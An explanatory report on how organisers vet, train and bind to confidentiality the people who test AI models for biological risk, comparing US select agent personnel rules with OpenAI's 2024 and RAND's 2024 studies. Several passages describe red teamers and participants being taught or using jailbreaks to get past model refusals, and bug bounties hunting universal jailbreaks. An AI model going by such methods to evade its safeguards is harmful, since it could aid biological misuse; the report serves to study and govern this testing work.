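# Screening, dual-use training and confidentiality agreements for people who test AI for biological risk

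## What testers are exposed to and how organisers screen them

Biosecurity testing of artificial intelligence checks whether a model could help someone start a disease outbreak or build a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards would stop that person. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and will discuss microbiology among many other subjects. The companies that build the models run these tests, as do government institutes and independent research groups. Software does some of the testing, and people do the rest. The human testers include biologists who question a model at length, students who attempt laboratory tasks with access to a chatbot, and programmers who look for ways around its filters.

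To learn whether a model gives dangerous help, testers have to ask for it and judge whether the answer is useful. Organisers therefore screen testers before admitting them, train them and require them to sign confidentiality agreements, though these steps can turn people away.

### Why people do the testing

Benchmarks are the cheapest tests and need almost no people to run. A computer puts a fixed set of questions to the model and typically marks the answers too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends benchmarks for baseline readings because evaluators can repeat them easily and use them to compare models.

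Benchmarks that test an AI model alone don't measure how well people use it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which novices, meaning people with little or no training in the biology concerned, attempted eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Some had help from AI models and others had only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. The models working alone often did better still, apparently because the novices did not use them as effectively as they could have. The models' scores alone would therefore have overestimated what these novices could do.

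Results from computer-based tasks may also carry over poorly to laboratory work. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the evidence that AI helps people with physical laboratory work is mixed, while the gains on computer-based tasks look larger. Bakker (2026) argues that developers should treat "harmful capability uplift" as a core safety measure. The term means the extra ability to cause harm that a user gets from a model, beyond what conventional tools give. Measuring it directly requires human users.

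Other tests need people for their judgement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information strung together, so one harmful-sounding answer is weak evidence of danger. Someone with years in the field can tell whether the whole chain would work or only sounds convincing.

AI agents may take over some of the testers' work. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), all of whom had run studies of people working with AI, suggested using agents as stand-in participants in pilot runs. Paskov and colleagues accept this only as a supplement, since an agent may not behave as a person would.

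### Four kinds of testing

In expert red teaming, specialists try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output. Anthropic's 2023 project took six months and more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who learned to converse with the model, get round its refusals and assess its answers. The method suits open-ended searching, because an expert who notices something odd can follow it up. It usually has no comparison group, so it is a poor way to measure how much difference the model makes to a user.

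In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model, usually with internet access in both groups, and then compare how well the groups do. But organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out, while OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next. A company document that mentions "uplift" may therefore not be describing a study with human participants.

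Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with their interviewees. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and six concerned biology. Researchers studying misuse cannot recruit actual attackers, so they use students, professionals or subject-matter experts, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's.

In a bug bounty, the developer offers a reward to outsiders who can defeat a model's safeguards, often by finding a universal jailbreak, which is one prompt that works across many forbidden questions. Bounty hunters use their own methods and need not be biologists.

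People must also write the questions and mark the answers, and marking answers to open-ended questions can be heavy work. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, put 1,010 questions to a model and had 15 experts grade the answers. The experts included microbiologists with doctoral-level training and people who knew how terrorists and states run covert operations. Each scored roughly 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and the likelihood that an ordinary user would accept them. They worked online at times that suited them, without whatever protection a supervised room gives.

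### What a tester carries away

Testers are most obviously exposed to hazardous biological information, which reaches question writers, graders, red teamers and, in smaller amounts, participants in uplift studies. Graders are in an especially sensitive position because marked answers are more useful to an attacker than unmarked ones. Ackerman and colleagues reasoned that their question set was less hazardous because it came without model answers, but the graders saw questions and answers together and decided which answers were right.

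How much a tester learns depends on what they could already find out. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards are weak, but it also means that people who test publicly available models may learn little that an ordinary customer could not.

Ordinary customers have no access to research-only models, which answer dangerous questions without refusing and which developers keep for testing. Evaluators want such a model because safeguards hide what a model knows. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many biological evaluations take place after a model is trained and before its developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's red teamers used a secure interface without the public service's monitoring and enforcement tools, but they still had to coax the model past its refusals.

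Testers still have a sense of where a model is strong after the organiser closes their accounts. Anthropic found that its models rarely gave expert-level help in most of the areas it examined but did so more often in others. It did not publish a list of the areas, but a red teamer who had worked across them would know where the models were stronger.

Testers may also learn of unfixed weaknesses in released models. Bounty hunters look for these, and red teamers often come across them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) puts specific weaknesses in the most restricted of three disclosure tiers, open only to those who need the information, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security bodies. The Forum would allow wider sharing once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months. The problem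 is harder with open-source models, because the developer's later fixes don't change copies that people have already downloaded. Ackerman and colleagues' model was open-source and refused few questions, so they withheld its name.

What testers learn stays sensitive for different lengths of time. A weakness loses its value once the developer fixes it, and familiarity with a research-only model matters less once public models catch up. Hazardous biological knowledge can stay dangerous for decades. A one-year secrecy period therefore makes sense for a jailbreak but little sense for a dangerous laboratory method.

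### Five safeguards

Organisers have five usual ways of managing the people they expose. A background check is a search of records, usually criminal records, before someone gains access. It protects the public, and the organiser's good name, from people with a known history of harm. It turns up only what some authority has already written down, so a person with bad intentions and a clean record passes. (A security clearance goes further: a government investigates the person and decides whether they may see classified information.)

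A nationality requirement limits testing to citizens of particular countries, or to citizens and permanent residents. It is meant to keep sensitive capabilities away from foreign states, and it may help the organiser comply with export law. But nationality is a very rough guide to a person's intentions. The requirement does not screen out dangerous people who meet it, and it excludes foreign specialists who pose no danger.

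Dual-use and confidentiality training teaches testers to recognise knowledge that can be used for both legitimate research and harm, and to handle it without spreading it. It protects the public from carelessness, and testers from mistakes that could end their careers. It cannot change the intentions of someone who means harm, and that person may even learn from it which information the organiser most wants to hide. Biosafety training is separate and is meant to prevent accidents and infections in the laboratory. Participants in the laboratory study *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) completed biosafety training before they started work.

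A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal specified information. It mainly protects the organiser, but it also protects the public when the information is dangerous. It restrains honest people and dishonest ones who fear a lawsuit, but punishing a leak in court does not make the information secret again.

An NDA can also cover things that outsiders have good reason to know, such as how well the organiser ran the test. Three of the 16 studies covered in interviews by Paskov and colleagues were unlikely to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. One interviewee said that researchers can include a right to publish in their contracts. Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on bargaining power, and a small research group that relies on a developer for access to its model may not have much.

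Informed consent is a participant's voluntary agreement after learning what a study involves and what its risks are. In the United States, the requirement comes mainly from the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with people. Under the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US Department of Health and Human Services, investigators must describe the foreseeable risks and tell participants that they may stop at any time without penalty. These requirements protect participants but not the public. When the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves the study, weighs its risks, it should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as the possibility that the findings might one day help an attacker.

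Consent forms and NDAs both deal with confidentiality, but they protect different parties. In a consent form, the organiser explains how far it will keep the participant's records private, while in an NDA the tester promises to keep the organiser's secrets. The right to withdraw does not contain information, because a participant who leaves a study halfway through still knows what they learned.

Organisers can reduce testers' exposure as well as vet them. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, acknowledged that this kind of research carries some risk of misuse. It limited that risk by running its study of novices entirely on computers, with no biological materials, a measure that does not require excluding anyone.

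### Subjects, workers and independent researchers

Which of these safeguards the law requires depends on the tester's legal status. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) examines whether people whom AI researchers hire online count as human research subjects, and argues that this depends on whether the data researchers analyse is about those people or only comes from them.

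Under this test, participants in an uplift study are research subjects because the study measures their performance, whereas a grader's scores are evidence about the model. Kaushik and colleagues argue that if a researcher could have done the grading personally without becoming a subject of the experiment, hiring someone else to do it does not make that person a subject either. The hired grader works as part of the research team, and the protections that apply are those of employment and workplace safety law.

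One person can be both a worker and a research subject. A virologist who writes test questions is a worker. If they later take the test so that researchers can compare novices with experts, their scores are data about them.

Red teamers are harder to classify as research subjects or non-subjects. Kaushik and colleagues discuss workers who provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies so that its builders could train it to behave better. These workers were probably not subjects, but the records could later be used to identify which of them had a talent for offensive language. If one team collects the records and releases them without names, and another team analyses the workers, ethics review may not be required for either project. Red-team transcripts in biology could similarly be used to identify who is good at extracting dangerous answers.

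The Common Rule applies only to institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it, and its definition of research excludes authorised operational activities in support of national security. Some testing by companies and governments therefore falls outside it, whatever the testers' role.

Independent researchers fit neither category well. A bounty hunter has no employer involved in the testing, is not a study participant, and deals with the developer mainly through the programme's terms. An NDA probably burdens independent researchers more than paid graders or student volunteers, because many of them build their reputations by publishing what they find.

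The distinction between research subjects and hired graders also affects screening. An IRB must find that a study selects its subjects equitably, given the study's purposes and setting, so an organiser who wants to admit only citizens to an uplift study covered by the Common Rule should expect to justify that to the board. An organiser hiring graders does not have to justify its criteria to an IRB.

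Organisers want testers who resemble attackers, but they also want to keep out anyone who might be one. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, advised the US standards agency NIST to support red teaming that assesses risks from a diverse set of actors. Each filter shrinks the pool of testers and probably makes it less diverse. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much, because the Frontier Model Forum's list of what developers should publish includes testers' expertise and their experience with the model, but not how the organiser screened them. Readers therefore have to rely on documented cases to learn which safeguards each organiser used, against which exposure, and how much those safeguards narrowed the pool.

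## Screening and dual-use training in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

US laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens have vetted their staff under federal law since 2003. Evidence from these laboratories includes two decades of figures on how many people were refused approval, a well-known case involving a suspected insider, and an attempt to measure how much the rules hindered research.

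The Federal Select Agent Program runs the vetting. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the government considers a potential severe threat to people, animals or plants, such as the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, manage the programme together. Any institution that possesses, uses or ships a select agent must register with one of them.

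The rules grew mostly in response to incidents. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces them to 1995, when an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law then prohibited private citizens from owning the bacteria. Regulations that took effect in 1997 covered only transfers between laboratories. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores, infecting 22 people and killing five. Congress responded with two laws, one defining who may not handle select agents and the other requiring the government to check everyone who asks for access. In April 2003 the FBI opened a unit to do these checks, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program*.

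### The security risk assessment

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* sets out the procedure, which begins with the employer:

1. The institution's Responsible Official, the employee who answers for its compliance, names the applicant on a registration form and sends it to the agency in charge of that institution.
2. The agency issues a unique Justice Department number for the applicant.
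3. The applicant completes an FBI form, which includes questions about criminal record, drug use and mental health. The Responsible Official reviews and signs it.
4. The institution sends the form to the FBI with two fingerprint cards.
5. FBI analysts search their databases and decide whether the applicant is a "restricted person".
6. The CDC or the Department of Agriculture then grants or denies access.

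The search covers far more than an ordinary employer's background check. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists fingerprint searches of criminal files, Defense Department records, Canadian police data, and immigration and terrorism records. Analysts search by name for warrants, no-fly listings, refused firearm purchases, court records, and mental health records from the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. They also check classified FBI databases, which cover ongoing investigations.

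The law bars twelve kinds of applicant. Four are people who have been convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, are under indictment for one, are fugitives, or were dishonourably discharged from the US armed forces. The law also bars unlawful drug users and anyone who has been committed to a mental institution or legally found to be a "mental defective", the statute's term. It excludes people in the country unlawfully, members of terrorist organisations and, unless they are permanent residents, nationals of states that the State Department designates as sponsors of terrorism. The other three kinds are people whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of a terrorism offence, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent group, or of working for a foreign power.

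Some of these categories exclude people who pose no obvious threat. The FBI tells applicants that cannabis use within the past year disqualifies them, even where state law allows it. The programme is much more open on nationality than a test limited to citizens and permanent residents, because a foreign researcher with a valid visa can pass unless they come from one of the few designated countries.

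Approval lasted five years in 2009, and the regulations now cap it at three. Between renewals, the FBI receives an automatic notice when police arrest an approved person. The FBI also enrols every foreign-born applicant in a Homeland Security service that reports later matches in that department's biometric system.

Institutions face further requirements for the most dangerous agents. A 2010 executive order directed the government to identify the agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties or economic devastation, and a federal panel chose 13, now called Tier 1. Institutions that hold them must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards, as Morse describes. They must also enrol these staff in an occupational health programme and run annual briefings on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. Each institution sets out the suitability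 procedure in its own security plan, so the check may differ between laboratories.

In its report for 2024, published in September 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered institutions, 52% of which were registered for Tier 1 agents. It had 8,902 active assessments and denied access to 18 people. These last two figures don't give a reliable refusal rate, because many of the active approvals date from earlier years. The FBI's cumulative figures give a better estimate of about one in 177. By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people.

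### The Ivins case and the debate over personnel reliability

The FBI's investigation of the anthrax letters led to someone who already had access to anthrax. In August 2008 the Justice Department announced that it had planned to seek an indictment of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for decades at the Army's infectious disease institute in Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had killed himself days earlier, so no court ever tested the evidence. The FBI's assessments began after the 2001 attack and could not have prevented it. But Ivins kept working with anthrax after they began, which cast doubt on whether a records search could find dangerous people.

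The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on the misuse of biological research, how to make people with access to dangerous pathogens more reliable. One option was a compulsory national "personnel reliability program" modelled on those in nuclear and chemical weapons work. Such programmes can include security clearances, psychological tests, drug tests, polygraph examinations, credit checks and continuing supervision.

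NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) recommended against a compulsory programme, mainly because the board found little evidence that the extra checks would identify an insider who meant harm. Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board thought finding malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". Security clearances take months and can uncover debts, affairs and foreign contacts, but none of these shows that a person would give in to coercion. The board considered credit checks "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors.

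It also expected the extra checks to do damage. A heavy burden might drive talented young scientists into other fields and push select agent research out of universities or out of the country. Isolating these researchers from their colleagues could even raise the risk of an insider attack.

The board preferred to strengthen the FBI assessment, for instance by making its twice-yearly search of terrorism databases permanent. It wanted the list of agents shortened or divided by risk, and the government divided it when it created Tier 1. Within laboratories, the board favoured managers who know their staff well and reporting by colleagues, with protection for those who report in good faith. NSABB's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* recorded a general lack of support for a two-person rule, under which nobody works alone with an agent.

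The board's case had gaps. Fewer than 1% of applicants turned out to be restricted, which the board took as a sign that institutions were already weeding out unsuitable people. The rate would also be low if very few unsuitable people applied, or if the FBI had no records on those who did. The board had also received no briefing on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, so it judged the value of insider screening without knowing what better screening might have found in the case that prompted the question.

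The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) put more weight on what happens after staff are admitted. It noted that people accused or convicted in several major US terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening, and it considered how employers might monitor staff. The later rules for Tier 1 agents move partly in that direction by requiring continuing assessments.

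### What a check can catch when malicious applicants are rare

If one applicant in 10,000 intended harm, and each of the FBI's 88,536 assessments was of a different person, about nine applicants would have been malicious. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, because nobody knows the real one, and renewals mean that there were fewer than 88,536 people. How many of the malicious applicants the check stopped would depend on how many had something on file.

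| Share of malicious applicants whom the check stops | Stopped | Approved | Malicious people among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56% (no likelier than anyone else to have a record) | 0.05 | 8.8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 0.9 | 1 in 100,000 |

All three rows are consistent with 500 refusals. Even in the bottom row, 98% of the people refused meant no harm, so the number of refusals mostly depends on how many ordinary applicants have a disqualifying history. It is almost no help in estimating how many attackers the check stops. If *p* is the share of applicants who mean harm and *s* is the share of those whom the check stops, then roughly *p* × (1 − *s*) of the approved people mean harm. The FBI publishes nothing that would let anyone work out *s*.

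A more searching test would flag too many harmless people. A psychological screen that identified 90% of malicious people and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would be far better than anything the NSABB found. If about one person in 10,000 were malicious, applying this screen to the 8,902 people with active approvals would flag about 445 harmless people and, on average, 0.8 malicious ones, or more than 500 false alarms for each real one. If malicious people were ten times as common, there would still be about 55 false alarms for each real one. Laboratories could not dismiss one worker in twenty on that basis, and they would probably come to ignore the result.

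Records checks can stop a person whom investigators already suspect. They may also discourage people who expect to fail, who then never appear in the statistics. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports that laboratories filed between 2004 and 2010, none of which involved theft, and the programme recorded no thefts in 2024. This evidence is consistent with the checks working but cannot establish it, because would-be thieves may be very rare.

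The same arithmetic applies to a company that vets 50 AI testers. If one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, the chance that the group includes at least one is about 0.5% before screening, and a check that stops half of such people lowers it to about 0.25%. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much damage one tester could do and how many good testers it turns away.

### What the rules cost research

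Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, used publication records to look for harm to science from the two laws. For research papers on anthrax and Ebola virus from before and after the laws, they tracked the number of papers, the arrival and departure of authors, and collaborations between institutions. They used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the select agent rules, as a control.

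Select agent research grew by most measures. Annual publications and funding rose, new researchers joined, and more institutions collaborated. The team had expected work to concentrate around a few gatekeeper institutions, but it did not. However, authors left the field faster than before, which the team did not see among *Klebsiella* researchers. Some of those who left may have been graduate students who had finished their degrees.

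The larger effect was on cost. Morse gives the number of papers per million dollars of research funding:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues estimated that the cost of select agent research rose two- to fivefold. The cost per paper also rose in the control field, and dividing by that rise leaves an increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

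Morse doubts that the regulations account for all of the lost efficiency. The study did not allow for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the expense of animal work in high-containment facilities. Universities were also charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants. Morse works at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, and so has a stake in the question, but the objections are sound. A sudden increase in funding could also lower output per dollar, since new laboratories take time to build and staff. The study is evidence that efficiency fell, but it does not establish how much of the fall was due to security rules, let alone to background checks.

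The study's findings on foreign collaboration are mixed. Joint papers by US and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but less common for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Vetting may not explain that decline, because the access rules apply to people who handle the live agent. Fear of legal trouble or the general political climate might explain it better. In interviews, most researchers said their partnerships had survived, though transfers of organisms had become slower and involved more paperwork.

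Surveys of researchers have found similar burdens. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of those surveyed by Sandia National Laboratories said the regulations affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the FBI assessment the most effective part of the rules. Such surveys probably make the rules look better than they are, since scientists who gave up select agent work would be unlikely to respond.

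Between the end of 2012 and 2024, the programme lost about a third of its 13,171 approved people and over 40% of its more than 400 registered facilities. Security costs may have led some of them to leave, but changes in research budgets and in the list of agents could also have reduced the numbers, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

### Dual-use policy and training

A person who passes the FBI's assessment may still do an experiment whose results would help an attacker. The United States has dealt with that problem through separate policies on "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for such research in their own portfolios, and a second policy (Federal Register, 2014) gave duties to the institutions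 that carry out the research. Both applied to a short list of agents and to seven kinds of experimental effect.

The seven effects remain the core of the subject. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps them with small changes of wording. An experiment raises concern if it could do any of these:

- make an agent's harmful consequences worse
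- disrupt immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- make it resistant to useful treatments, or help it evade detection
- increase its stability, its transmissibility or the ability to spread it
- change which hosts or tissues it infects
- make a host population more susceptible to it
- recreate an eradicated or extinct agent

Under the older policies, a match led to review and a plan to reduce the risk. The 2026 policy bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the effects, and could have serious consequences for society. Projects that might qualify go to an independent review body. Scientists must attest in writing whether a proposal meets either definition before they apply for federal money. If work in progress turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research,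 they must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years because of violations.

Researchers learn these categories mainly from their own institutions. The 2026 policy requires any institution with federal life-science funding to develop a course on dangerous gain-of-function research, make it an annual requirement, and keep a record of everyone who accepts the policy. These records show that scientists have been told the rules, but they are weak evidence that those scientists would recognise a borderline experiment, and the policy does not require institutions to test this. Staff with access to Tier 1 agents also have a yearly insider-threat briefing, which is more about colleagues' behaviour than the content of experiments. Dual-use training has also spread beyond laboratories. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity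 consultancy, gave it to the participants in OpenAI's 2024 study.

The policy behind the training has been unstable. A revision issued in 2024 was to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that it "vastly expands" the agents and experiments subject to review and adds substantial burdens. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement within months. By September the deadlines had passed with no new policy (Reason, 2025). The replacement came on 20 July 2026 and superseded the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

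The 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research is still not fully in force. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the largest US funder of biomedical research, keeps all projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency issues detailed requirements. The notice gave federal agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to write them. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed the guidance as pending in the second half of that month. Courses built on the 2024 policy now teach superseded rules, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to put the annual training in place.

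Most AI testing falls outside the 2026 prohibition. Purely computational research remains permissible unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of foreign concerns. But the policy applies when a proposal includes plans to make computer-generated designs in a laboratory. Companies that do life-science research without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. Under the policy, reviewers may count information hazards as a societal harm. The policy also directs the White House science office to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

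## OpenAI's 2024 biological threat study and what developers have reported since

The select agent rules cover people who handle dangerous organisms, not people who only read and write about them. So when OpenAI wanted 100 people to research how someone might make a biological weapon, it had to set its own conditions for taking part. It published them with the results in January 2024, and the study remains the best-documented example of an AI developer vetting its testers.

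### Who took part in OpenAI's study, and on what terms

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an effort to build a "tripwire", a test that would warn the company once a model made dangerous biological information easier to get than the internet already does. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 student-level participants who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, it randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4, then its leading model.

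Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that also trained the participants, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of producing a biological weapon. Every participant attempted all five. A Gryphon expert marked the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the marks.

OpenAI took five precautions with the participants:

1. All of them were US citizens or permanent residents.
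2. All of them passed a criminal background check.
3. All of them received training in dual-use research, confidentiality and the use of language models.
4. All of them signed a non-disclosure agreement.
5. All of them gave informed consent through Gryphon Scientific's IRB process.

In the dual-use training, Gryphon defined the term, explained its implications and covered the seven experimental effects singled out in US policy. It gave examples from drug development, media and communication research, and language models, weighing the benefits of the research against the potential for misuse in each case. A laboratory scientist would learn similar material, but the participants weren't designing experiments, so much of it was background for them.

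The confidentiality training suited the risk better. Gryphon told participants that what they produced could help an attacker even if all of it came from public sources, because they would be collecting and ordering the information. It barred them from discussing the content of the evaluation, posting about it online, saving anything they had generated, or using mobile phones and other restricted devices during the session.

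OpenAI wrote the third part of the training, on getting good answers from a model. It covered sensible habits, such as asking for evidence, and some jailbreaks. Teaching 100 people these ways to get round a model's safeguards probably added only a little to what they knew, since OpenAI described the jailbreaks as common.

Every precaution on the list depends on records or good faith, but OpenAI also took one that would have worked against a participant with a clean record and bad intentions. Each of the five tasks concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so the answers did not combine into instructions for any one weapon. As a result, OpenAI could measure how people did at each stage, but not whether anyone could complete a single project.

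Experts worked under tighter control than students because some of them had a research-only version of GPT-4. All 50 experts, including the 25 who had only the internet, worked at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones and a proctor watched their screens. This also kept conditions the same for both groups of experts and let the proctor catch anyone in the internet-only group who turned to an AI model. OpenAI encrypted the connection to the models, ran them on isolated servers and cut off access when the experiment ended.

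The students used the standard GPT-4 in live, supervised sessions. OpenAI mentions the secure site and the confiscated phones only for the experts, so it apparently relied more on the training and the NDA for the students.

Participants had their own reasons to want confidentiality. OpenAI recorded which websites they consulted and saved their exchanges with the model, so it held a record of particular people looking up how to make biological weapons. This could embarrass them badly if it leaked with their names attached. The consent process was the place to settle how far the organisers would protect such records. Unusually, Gryphon wrote the tasks, trained the participants and marked their answers, and the ethics review went through its process too. This isn't improper, since universities also review their own staff's research, but OpenAI does not explain whether the board was Gryphon's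 own or an outside one.

Other gaps make it hard for another organiser to copy the protocol. OpenAI does not say which offences would have disqualified someone, which records it searched, or how long the NDA lasted. It also does not say how many applicants failed, so nobody can work out how much the conditions reduced the pool of candidates.

### What the security cost the science

OpenAI said it stopped at 100 participants because of information hazards, cost and time. It wanted a study that it could repeat, but each repetition would create another group of people who had researched biological weapons, and similar studies by other developers would add more. The company therefore tried to expose as few people as it could to this information without spoiling the experiment, and accepted that it would detect only very large effects.

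Keeping a study small limits exposure only if nobody has to run it again, and OpenAI designed its 2024 study to be repeated. A study that is too small to answer its question still exposes everyone who takes part. Three inconclusive studies of 100 people expose as many people as one study of 300, which would have a much better chance of answering the question.

Security requirements also limited the sessions to five hours, but 98 of the 100 participants finished in time, and the median was just over three hours in both groups. Still, the tasks took an average of only 20 or 30 minutes each, which is too short to show what a determined person could do with a model over several weeks.

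Because of the security measures, the GPT-4 models in the study also could not browse the web or run data analysis, although an attacker with an ordinary OpenAI subscription would have had both features. Participants could look things up themselves and paste in what they found, but OpenAI acknowledged that these tools might have made the models noticeably more useful.

OpenAI intended the student group to represent people with limited training, but the students had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than planned. The company attributed this to its recruitment method and declined to draw strong conclusions from their results. It did not discuss whether the background check, the NDA or the nationality rule had affected who took part. These conditions may have contributed if older students were more willing to accept them, but the published data are not enough to tell.

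Security restrictions also made the two groups hard to compare. Only the experts got the unrestricted, research-only model, so they differed from the students in both their training and the model they used. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts', and students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. If the model helped experts more than students, OpenAI could not tell how much of the difference came from expertise and how much from fewer refusals. Giving both groups the same model would have separated these effects, but OpenAI would have had to either let students use the unrestricted version or withhold it from everyone.

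Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' mean accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant once OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. These results are now dated, because the study's standard model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and novices with recent models have since done far better on computer-based tasks, as in Zhang's study.

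OpenAI also found that dangerous material, including step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice, was easier to find online than it had expected. That weakens the case for requiring confidentiality from the 50 participants who had only the internet, at least about the biology, although they also saw the tasks, which OpenAI did not publish because it considered them an information hazard. The case is stronger for the 25 experts who used the research-only model, because the public could not buy access to it. OpenAI nevertheless applied the same five precautions to all 100 participants and varied only the physical security.

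OpenAI described the security requirements as non-negotiable and named them among the main causes of the study's cost, along with paying enough people for enough hours.

### RAND's red-team cells

In the same month, RAND, a US research organisation that advises government, published a study on a similar question, with a different way of handling people. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), researchers played attackers in teams of three, called cells. Each cell had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a complete plan for one of four fictional scenarios. Some cells had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored how workable the plans were on a nine-point scale.

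The cells differed in who belonged to them:

| Type of cell | Number | Members' background | Score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | Suggested mix of a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language-model experience | 3.52 on average with the internet only, 3.30 with a model |
| Crimson | 2 | Operational experience, but little in biology or language models | 2.12 and 1.25, both with a model |
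| Black | 1 | Highly experienced with language models, but not in biology or operations | 5.24, with a model |

The gap between red cells with a model and those without was small enough to be due to chance. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a cell probably mattered more than whether it had a model. The evidence for this is thin because it rests largely on three extra cells. The black cell also started late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the joint discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off its score would leave about 4.7, still higher than all but one of the other 14 plans. The researchers' review of the chat records suggested that the cell did well because it read published research carefully, and that its skill with jailbreaks made no difference.

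If the make-up of a team matters this much, screening testers also affects the result. A rule that excluded most people of one background could change the average more than the model does, and readers who saw only the average would not know why.

RAND rejected a common proposal to use researchers with security clearances to test AI for national security purposes. Mouton and colleagues stated that neither the research nor the selection of researchers involved clearances or classified information. They wanted a range of people because attackers are varied too. Some members of the cells knew little about past biological attacks, and RAND accepted this because it wanted to see whether a model could supply the missing knowledge.

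RAND instead restricted how participants worked. The cells worked inside a protected network and reached the models only through a purpose-built chat page. They could not use the dark web, printed material or sources in other languages. Like OpenAI, RAND gave participants some guidance on jailbreaking. It also kept the names of the two models out of its report.

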